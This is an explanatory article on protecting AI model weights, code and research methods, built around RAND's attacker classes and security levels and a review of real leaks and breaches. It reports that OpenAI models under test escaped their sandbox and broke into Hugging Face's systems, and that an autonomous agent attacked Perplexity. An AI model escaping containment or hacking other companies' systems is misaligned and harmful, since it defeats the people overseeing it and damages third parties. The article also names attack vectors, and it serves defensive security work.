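# Protecting proprietary AI models, code and weights, and what leaked code or architecture gives an attacker

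## What an AI company holds and why others want it

Protecting proprietary AI models is a branch of information security that covers trained models, the software that trains and runs them, and the know-how behind both. Rival firms, criminals and governments all have reasons to want these things. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, such as controlling who can log in to what, but the main asset is unusual. A trained model is a file that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and it works for anyone who has a copy.

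A model's weights file contains the numbers the model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights as constants, and produces a score for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the file to themselves and let customers use the model through an API, an interface that takes in requests and sends back answers. The company's other assets vary widely in size, where they are stored and what an outsider could do with them.

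### The inventory

| Asset | Where it lives | Size | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data-centre storage and the memory of the chips running the model | Up to terabytes | Run the model, alter it, pass it on |
| Training code | Company repositories, researchers' machines | Tens of thousands of lines for a full pipeline | Repeat or adapt the training, given data and compute |
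| Serving code | Production servers, some of them rented | An ordinary software project | Run models more cheaply; look for flaws in the service |
| Agent harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and permissions) | Company servers, often also the customer's machine | An ordinary software project | Build a similar product on another model; study the permission checks |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Text placed before each conversation | A few lines to many pages | Imitate the product; read its written rules |
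| Architecture (the model's type, layers and internal sizes) | Code, design documents, engineers' memories | Small enough to memorise | Build a similar model; run stolen weights |
| Algorithmic insights (methods that make AI better or cheaper) | Code, documents, conversations, people's heads | One sentence to a whole codebase | Improve models not yet built |
| Hidden reasoning (the working a model writes before its answer) | The provider's servers, new with each request | A few lines to many pages per answer | Train a rival model on it |

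At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, put frontier models (those that match or exceed the best of their time) in the terabyte range. This size helps defenders, because copying terabytes takes time and is visible in network traffic.

RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under seven dollars for a million words. Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, since a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

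A company that sells access to a model also cannot keep the weights file locked away, and every site where the model runs holds something worth stealing. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes how commercial models run on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many places at once, while the same file stays unchanged across millions of requests.

RAND left architecture out of its 2024 study partly because it is hard to guard. An engineer can carry it out of the building in memory, and many people need to know it, from researchers improving the model to engineers making it run faster. RAND also left out training data because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, which gives the company less exclusive control over it.

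The harness and the system prompt, neither of which contains any weights, are the assets closest to the customer. A coding agent that edits files on a user's laptop needs some of its software installed there, which is how the source of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, leaked.

The newest of these assets is hidden reasoning, the record of how a model reached an answer. Providers withhold, summarise or encrypt it because a rival's model can learn more from it than from the answer alone. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, and Townsend was concerned that such traces could make it cheaper to copy a model's abilities.

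### Weights and methods

Algorithmic insights need a closer definition, since the term covers so much. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to the weights study, define them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and sort them by when they apply:

- Training-time insights include new architectures, ways of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with model size, data and computing power.
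- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. Fine-tuning methods belong here.
- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. Examples are storing weights at lower precision and building a better harness.

They exclude weights, raw datasets and anything already public, such as the basic algorithm for training neural networks.

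The same insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, and a spy could go after any of the three. Some insights are also visible from outside. Competitors could see that "reasoning models" worked as soon as the first ones went on sale, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. Even a very valuable idea can be easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough that experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

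Someone who steals a frontier model's weights immediately has a working product and can run it or fine-tune it without doing any research. A stolen method produces nothing by itself, but the holder can apply it to one generation of models after another and adapt it to other hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and conclude that some insights are worth more than any single model, because they amount to the capacity to build frontier AI.

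Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A spy who obtained the core technique before researchers published it would have had no model to deploy. But a developer with that knowledge could have made every language model it trained afterwards markedly more usable, and the gain would have compounded with each generation.

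The value of a stolen secret depends on who receives it. A training recipe is worth little to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though they could still sell it to someone who has them. Post-training and inference methods require less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these are cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to a model whose weights are free to download. The assumption that only a big laboratory could use a secret is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much priority to give to protecting these methods.

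### What a year's lead is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the requirement shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which they round to threefold.

If a developer uses this year's methods to train a model with $100 million of computing, a rival using last year's methods would need about $280 million of computing to match it. A rival using methods two years old would need $800 million. If the rival spent only $100 million on computing and used last year's methods, it would get a model the leader could have made for about $35 million.

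The laggard can instead catch up by buying more computing power. The computing power used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the same report. At that pace, the laggard would make up the missing factor of 2.8 in about eight months, provided the leader made no progress in the meantime.

These calculations give an upper limit on what a typical theft is worth. The halving time is an average across the whole field's progress, much of which is published, and a single stolen technique provides only a small part of a year's gains. The technique also loses value as others discover it independently, which takes weeks for some methods and years for others. The data also only run to 2023.

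The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much good methods can get out of limited hardware. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute at least part of this to algorithmic innovation. They also caution that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million covered only the final training run, while outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

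### Motives

Commercial copying is the most obvious motive. A competitor with stolen weights could fine-tune the model and sell it at what *CloakLM* calls "negligible marginal cost", wiping out the original developer's advantage. Competitors can also try to copy a model without its weights by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of running large distillation campaigns against Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

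States have a broader interest. A government that obtains leading methods can partly offset a shortage of chips, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase years of a country's technological lead and intensify the race between powers. Copying is already a diplomatic issue. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

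Other thieves would want the model without the safeguards meant to stop it from doing harm. Many of these safeguards are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and anyone who has the weights can train that tendency away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, adds that a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that keeps legitimate developers careful.

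A fourth motive is to find flaws. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use freely downloadable models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where the provider's monitoring makes the search harder. The closed model's own weights would be more useful for this than those of any similar model.

Ordinary criminals may only want free use of expensive models. They steal the digital keys that customers use to reach a model, then resell the access. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that Google's investigators found some victims had fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

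### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of the system they can see. An attacker with **black-box** access can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Every attempt passes through the company's servers, so the company can log it, slow it down or close the account.

**White-box** access means holding the weights and the code needed to run them. The attacker can then calculate exactly how a small change to an input would shift the model's output, and can do this unobserved on a private machine as many times as they like.

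**Grey-box** access is anything between black-box and white-box access. For example, an attacker might know the architecture or have read the harness's source code, but not have the weights. They still have to test attacks on the live service or on a substitute they build themselves, but they start with a better idea of where to look for weaknesses.

Developers grant access in finer steps than these. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that starts with models no outsider can use and moves through apps, APIs, APIs that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and weights anyone can download. Only the most open releases, at the far end of the scale, also include the training code and data. Someone who downloads the weights of Meta's Llama models has white-box access but still lacks the code that trained them. It therefore helps to assess access separately for each asset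 in the inventory. An outsider who steals weights goes directly from black-box to white-box access, while one who obtains leaked code or architecture usually gets only grey-box access.

### Thefts and leaks on record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. That finding now needs qualifying, because in October 2026 intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies. Fireworks confirmed that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed. According to that summary, they wanted access keys to resell,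 so the weights may have been incidental.

Access does not prove that anyone took the files, and these were customers' partly trained models rather than a frontier developer's finished one. The finding appears to hold for finished frontier models, since no leading developer had publicly confirmed a theft of its weights as of early December 2026.

In 2024, RAND counted at least one and perhaps two permanent leaks of models then near the top of the field. Meta had shared the weights of LLaMA with approved researchers, and in March 2023 a copy appeared online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older Mistral model. In both cases, people who had received the weights legitimately, or someone close to them, passed them on without anyone breaking into the company. Defences designed only to keep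 intruders out would have stopped neither leak. A leak has the same consequence as a theft, because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

The public record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technologies, which put know-how at risk, though apparently no algorithms or training data. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its employees and board that April but not the public, because it believed the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual. The public learned of the breach from press reports the following year. A company might also keep quiet about stolen weights, or not know that it had lost them, so the lack of a confirmed theft of frontier model weights is only weak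 evidence that none has happened.

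## Choosing which attackers to defend against

A company has to decide, for each asset, how capable an attacker it means to keep out. Defences that would stop a foreign intelligence service can slow research badly, and few companies could tolerate them for every file. But if a company defends a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars only against amateurs, an ordinary criminal gang could steal it. RAND's 2024 study of model weights gave developers common terms for this decision. It sorts attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

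### Five classes of attacker

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, legitimate access |
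| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades |

Each class describes a single operation, regardless of who runs it. A leading state can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserves OC5 effort for a handful of targets. Budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, so a company that moves from SL2 to SL3 must defend against attackers with a hundred times the money.

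OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a senior researcher who has little money or hacking skill but can already open the files. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The security levels are numbered to match the attacker classes. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attacks, a system at SL2 can probably stop most OC2 attacks, and so on. The claim is weaker for SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes and wrote separate requirements for algorithmic insights, so WSL3 refers to protecting weights and ISL3 to protecting insights.

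### The routes in

Both studies list attack vectors, which are individual techniques that bring an attacker closer to the asset. A real operation usually chains several together. The weights study lists 38 vectors and the insights study lists 44, in the same nine categories.

| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
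| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Finding a less protected copy of the file |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Recovering a model's parameters by querying it |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Bribing an employee or placing a spy as a job candidate |
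| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Eavesdropping on a meeting |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Taking a storage device out of an office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Corrupting outside code that the company uses |

The first four categories, which cover conventional hacking, include 15 vectors for stealing weights but only 10 for stealing insights. Human intelligence, surveillance and physical access account for 15 vectors for weights and 25 for insights. Some of the difference arises because the two studies divide their lists more or less finely, but six of the vectors for insights are new. These include risks from former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder, any of which could be enough to steal an idea.

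The experts in the insights study rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1 attackers: exposed credentials, wrongly configured systems, former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and software supply chain compromises. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that most of these work because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. For example, about 5.5 in every 1,000 code changes saved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, contain an unprotected secret such as a password.

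Other vectors depend on the attacker's budget. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, and one sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 attacker could afford only the cheapest, and would have no money left for the rest of the operation. In the weights study, RAND found eight vectors that were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for ordinary cybercriminals may have no defence against any of them.

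### How the experts reached their ratings

The ratings are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people for the weights study, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Most interviewees commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and the published scores show roughly the middle of expert opinion rather than a calculated average.

For the insights study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts judged whether each attack vector was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many of the experts thought an attack feasible, not that it often succeeds. The panel had three specialists in human intelligence but only one in supply chain attacks and one in AI research.

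The weights scores estimate the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 defences, but a popular target will face many operations. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Experts agreed strongly on what SL1 and SL2 require, but less on the higher levels. Some of the experts in the weights study thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The insights panel split by profession on physical security. Some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that the others have never seen, since national security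 experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The ratings are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what states can do.

### A worked example

A company might have the weights of a frontier model that cost $200 million to train, a training recipe that lets it build models more cheaply than its rivals, and a coding application that customers install on their own machines.

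The weights file needs the strongest protection. A full-budget OC3 operation would cost a thief 0.5% of what the company spent on training, and an OC4 operation would cost 5%, so either would be a bargain. A $1 billion OC5 operation would cost five times as much as training the model. That makes no commercial sense, but a state may have strategic reasons to go ahead and can reuse many of the tools it pays for. WSL4 is therefore a reasonable target. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly proposes that unreleased models that pose more risk than the company's best public model should, at a minimum, be able to withstand OC4 attackers.

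Neither RAND study estimates what the levels would cost, but both describe what a company has to sacrifice to reach them. WSL4 requires four independent layers of security, compared with two for WSL3, as well as specialised hardware and possibly changes to how the company sets up its data centres. RAND generally recommends getting one level working well before investing in the next. The company would therefore aim for WSL3 first, but start immediately on the parts of WSL4 that take years.

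Choosing a security level for the training recipe is harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company could reasonably combine WSL4 for its weights with ISL2 for its insights if it believes the weights are the likelier target. ISL2 costs little because much of it is standard practice. But it aims to stop opportunistic outsiders, and a single engineer could steal this recipe. ISL3 is designed with insiders in mind, but it noticeably limits how staff work, for example by banning the use of personal devices for research.

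ISL3 is a better choice than ISL4 for protecting a training recipe, unless the company expects the recipe to stay both secret and useful for years. The argument for ISL4 is that the organisations with enough computing power to use the recipe are mostly large companies and states, and states are the ones that can mount OC4 operations. But ISL4 restricts foreign travel and remote work for the researchers the company most wants to keep, and the recipe loses value as competitors discover it for themselves.

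No security level can keep the installed application secret, because every customer has a copy. The company should assume that attackers will read it, keep passwords and access keys out of it, and protect the unreleased code and build systems at SL2. The extra cost is small. The levels concern secrecy, but a tampered update could harm every customer, so the company may want to protect its release process more strongly than secrecy alone would justify.

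These choices work only if the three sets of systems are separate. If the application's developers can log in to the research network, an intruder who gets past SL2 defences may be able to reach the recipe. Extra spending on defending one route does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a second copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop would undo most of the benefit of WSL4.

### What developers promise and who checks

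The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, its third tier of safeguards. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on withstanding the world's best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April 2026.

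According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy made SL4 an industry-wide recommendation and dropped a commitment to pause development if the required protections were not ready. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the change means a customer or government cannot count on SL4 from Anthropic by any particular date.

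Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also covers fewer kinds of insider than SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's control from the attackers it covers. SL3 covers insiders up to a senior member of the research team, so meeting the amended ASL-3 standard would not by itself show that a company had reached SL3.

The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. This is Security Level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, who are largely the attackers in OC3. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the previous version reserved a higher level, Security Level 4,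 for models able to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 ties the company's promises to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework after finding that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and would recommend security controls to outside testers.

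Companies do not publish their security levels, so their progress is harder to establish. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, while a few might have begun work on SL4 and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, but presented this as a personal estimate, and it is now a year and a half old.

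Outside checks are limited. Anthropic commissions a third party roughly once a year to review whether it followed its own procedures, but not the results. Anthropic must also obtain an external review of its risk report when the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one at other times. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders oversees the framework. The newsletter analysis of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework's reliance on internal judgement.

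*AI Security Priorities* ranks better methods for auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important needs. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. The case for outside audits does not depend on trusting the paper, because without them companies decide for themselves whether they have kept their promises.

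### Whether any company can keep out a determined state

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" to achieve, and that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite spending heavily on security. States also hack on a scale far beyond what a company can match. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

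AI companies face particular difficulties. Thiergart points out that many of their technical staff are not US citizens, that government security clearances take too long, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site to work beside a data centre.

Even so, Thiergart's task force hopes to give American developers the option of SL5 by about 2028. It plans to adapt government methods where they fit and to simplify systems radically, because every extra component gives attackers another possible way in. RAND's list of SL5 measures offers some support for this goal, since it left out anything that needed new scientific research or might prove impossible. Much of the remaining work is engineering, though RAND expects a company to need help from national security agencies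 to do it.

The disagreement depends partly on what the model has to do while protected. A company could keep a weights file on a heavily guarded, isolated network, but a model that answers millions of customers has to stay connected to the outside world. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a model can serve users at all under SL5. SL5 is therefore a research goal for a commercial model in 2026. SL4 is a more useful target, and it also makes an OC5 attack harder, even if it cannot stop one.

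Governments could also try to discourage the attacks. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage first in importance, ahead of every technical measure.

### Attackers that are not people

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI admitted this, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The security company Akamai says OpenAI had switched off the safety filters to test the models' hacking ability. The intrusion lasted two and a half days and involved 17,600 recorded actions, or about five a minute, with nobody directing it.

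A second case became public in December. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes two weeks of attempts, in late October and early November, to steal cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity. The attacker ran a freely available agent harness that was almost fully autonomous. It sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes and used more than 40 throwaway accounts, so no single account showed the whole pattern. Perplexity kept the attacker out, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

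Both cases are hard to place on a scale based on staff and budgets. The Hugging Face intrusion would rank near the bottom by headcount and duration, yet it was a sustained campaign inside another company's systems. RAND's definitions still apply because they class an operation by whether it is *comparable* to the work of one person, ten people or a hundred. An agent that does the work of ten experienced hackers belongs in OC3 even if a teenager started it. But it is no longer safe to assume that an attacker with little money or experience is weak. The experts also gave their feasibility ratings, the most recent in 2025, before either incident.

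The change is greatest for attacks carried out entirely online. An AI agent can cheaply try thousands of ways in, so a company should expect more attempts at every level. It cannot easily bribe an engineer, enter a building or acquire access that a state has spent decades preparing, so OC4 and OC5 operations still depend heavily on people. Sophos, another security company, notes that the Hugging Face intrusion used familiar techniques: exploiting a flaw, stealing credentials and using them to move deeper. Established defences still work against these techniques, as Perplexity's did. This is a reason for the company in the worked example to finish its SL2 measures everywhere before paying for anything more exotic.

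The Hugging Face intrusion also started inside an AI developer's own test environment. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that companies should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic similarly plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and the models themselves.

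## Keeping source code and research methods inside the company

A company can confine its weights to a few guarded servers, but its staff have to read source code and research notes to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe copies spreading to researchers' laptops, email attachments, chat logs, shared documents, abandoned branches of code and drafts of conference talks. This material can leak in four main ways: the company publishes it by accident, loses control of an employee's account, runs outside software that attackers have tampered with, or employs someone who takes it.

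### Publishing by mistake

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that anyone could download the complete source code of Claude Code. Anthropic distributes the coding tool through npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Developers normally compress a program before publishing it there, which removes the comments and shortens the names in the code, so the program still runs but is hard to read. The build software can also produce a source map, a file that matches the compressed code to the original so that developers can trace errors. Customers don't need it.

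Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map included. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, the map pointed to an archive of the original code that anyone could download from Anthropic's cloud storage. Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on, creates source maps unless a developer turns them off. Within hours, people had copied more than 512,000 lines of code to public repositories. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it involved no customer data or credentials.

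The leak required two mistakes. Anthropic shipped a map file that it should have kept internal, and it left the archive that the file pointed to open to anyone. If the storage had required a login, outsiders could not have opened the archive.

Anthropic had already included full source maps in 2025 versions of Claude Code, which it later withdrew, and InfoQ reports that the March leak was the third error of this type. Less than a week before that leak, outsiders had found internal documents about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly accessible data cache. Telling staff to be more careful is unlikely to fix an error that keeps recurring.

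A better remedy is a release gate, an automatic step that checks the finished package and blocks its release if anything is wrong. The gate has to check the finished package because the build software creates the source map after code review, so it never appears in the repository that reviewers read. The gate should unpack the same file that customers will download and compare its contents with a list of permitted files. A list of forbidden files is weaker because it catches only the problems someone has thought of. The gate can also search the package for access keys and addresses of internal storage, and hold back any release that is much larger than the last one.

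These checks are quick and need no special equipment. They also address a common problem. RAND's earlier study of model weights found that more than 11% of reported data breaches in the United States involved organisations disclosing the data by accident.

### Taking over an employee's account

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public help forum to its main internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They had permission to look for flaws in OpenAI's own systems under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report them. The account by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, shows how three separate weaknesses combined:

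- **The forum server.** OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a discussion platform that another company hosts. Members can upload images, and Discourse passed some of them to an image-processing library that lacked a security fix its developers had made the year before. The researchers used this flaw to take control of the server on 25 July.
- **The sign-on system.** People can log in to the forum with their OpenAI account. The forum server then holds a token, a string of characters that proves who the user is. The tokens from the forum also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.
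- **The connected services.** Employees can link ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to other services. One employee's account had a link to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its internal code.

To prove they had access, the researchers used the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the internal repository. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC on 25 July, and OpenAI confirmed that evening that it had fixed its side of the problem. OpenAI later paid them $6,500. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates these events to June, but Hacktron's own timeline gives July dates and times.

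According to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the repository contains OpenAI's secrets for making models faster and more efficient, but no weights. Accounts differ on how much the researchers saw. They say they chose a proof that would keep them from learning anything sensitive. 张 reports that they read some files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised the contents might be sensitive, while OpenAI found only "limited" reading of code changes and information about the repository.

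The image flaw alone would have given the researchers control of only a discussion forum. The more serious failure was that ChatGPT accepted a login token that the user had given to the forum. A token should name the one service it is for, and every other service should reject it. OpenAI could also have kept employees' work accounts separate from the accounts they use on public sites, so that a flaw in the forum would not have exposed any account with access to internal code.

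Further checks could have limited the damage once the researchers had an employee's account. At ISL3, RAND's third level of protection for research methods, systems grant access based partly on the user's project, location and device. If an internal repository had applied this rule to requests from AI agents, it might have rejected one that began on a stranger's computer.

OpenAI had also left a gap in its testing. Its bug bounty programme excluded the forum, the first link in this chain, because Discourse hosts it, so outside researchers were not meant to test it. A company may have good reasons not to invite attacks on a supplier, but it then has to test for itself what an intruder on the supplier's server could reach. OpenAI now does something like this continuously. In *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes how the company uses AI models to search its own systems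 for "overly privileged identities" and "unintentional trust boundaries".

The intrusion needed little money, but the people behind it were professional security researchers who had been studying AI companies for months. Hacktron's chief technology officer described them as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex, but they used a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to qualified security specialists. That model's first attempts failed, but Anthropic then released a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, which found a way in the next day. According to figures from the security company ThreatDown, cited by 张, criminals can buy similar access for as little as $800, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker.

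### Outside code

AI developers rely on thousands of software packages written by others, and an attacker who corrupts one package can reach everyone who installs it. On the day that Claude Code's source leaked, an unrelated attack hit axios, an npm package that Claude Code depends on. For about three hours, npm distributed two versions of axios containing a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. According to InfoQ, anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during those hours may have received it. On a developer's laptop, such a program could copy any source code the developer can read.

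AI researchers were exposed in the same way in December 2022. Attackers replaced a component of the test versions of PyTorch, a software library widely used to train neural networks, and extracted sensitive data from computers that installed the replacement.

The main defence is version pinning, which means the company builds its software only from versions of outside code that its staff have reviewed and approved. A build with a pinned version of axios would not have included the two corrupted releases. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place this measure at ISL3, together with a rule that staff open unfamiliar code only on systems that hold no research files.

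The drawback of pinning is that a company that holds back every update will eventually hold back an important security fix. In the Hacktron case, the forum was vulnerable because it still used an old version of an image library a year after the developers had fixed it. A company that pins therefore needs a faster route for security fixes, with someone responsible for deciding which updates qualify.

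Some protection has to come from the services that distribute the code. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes changes GitHub has made to npm and to its automated build service, intended to make it harder for attackers to steal credentials and spread from one package to the next.

Stolen code can cause trouble long after a company has closed the original security gap. Mistral code leaked in May 2026, and in September someone offered Mistral code for sale. The company denied a new breach, and the code looked much like the May material, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). A company in this position has to establish quickly whether it is dealing with an old leak or a current intruder. This is easier if every copy of a sensitive file carries its own hidden marker, a measure RAND recommends from ISL4. A sample from the seller would then show which copy had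 leaked and roughly when.

### People who already have access

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. The stolen files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied text from internal documents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He did this for about a year from May 2022, while building ties with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China.

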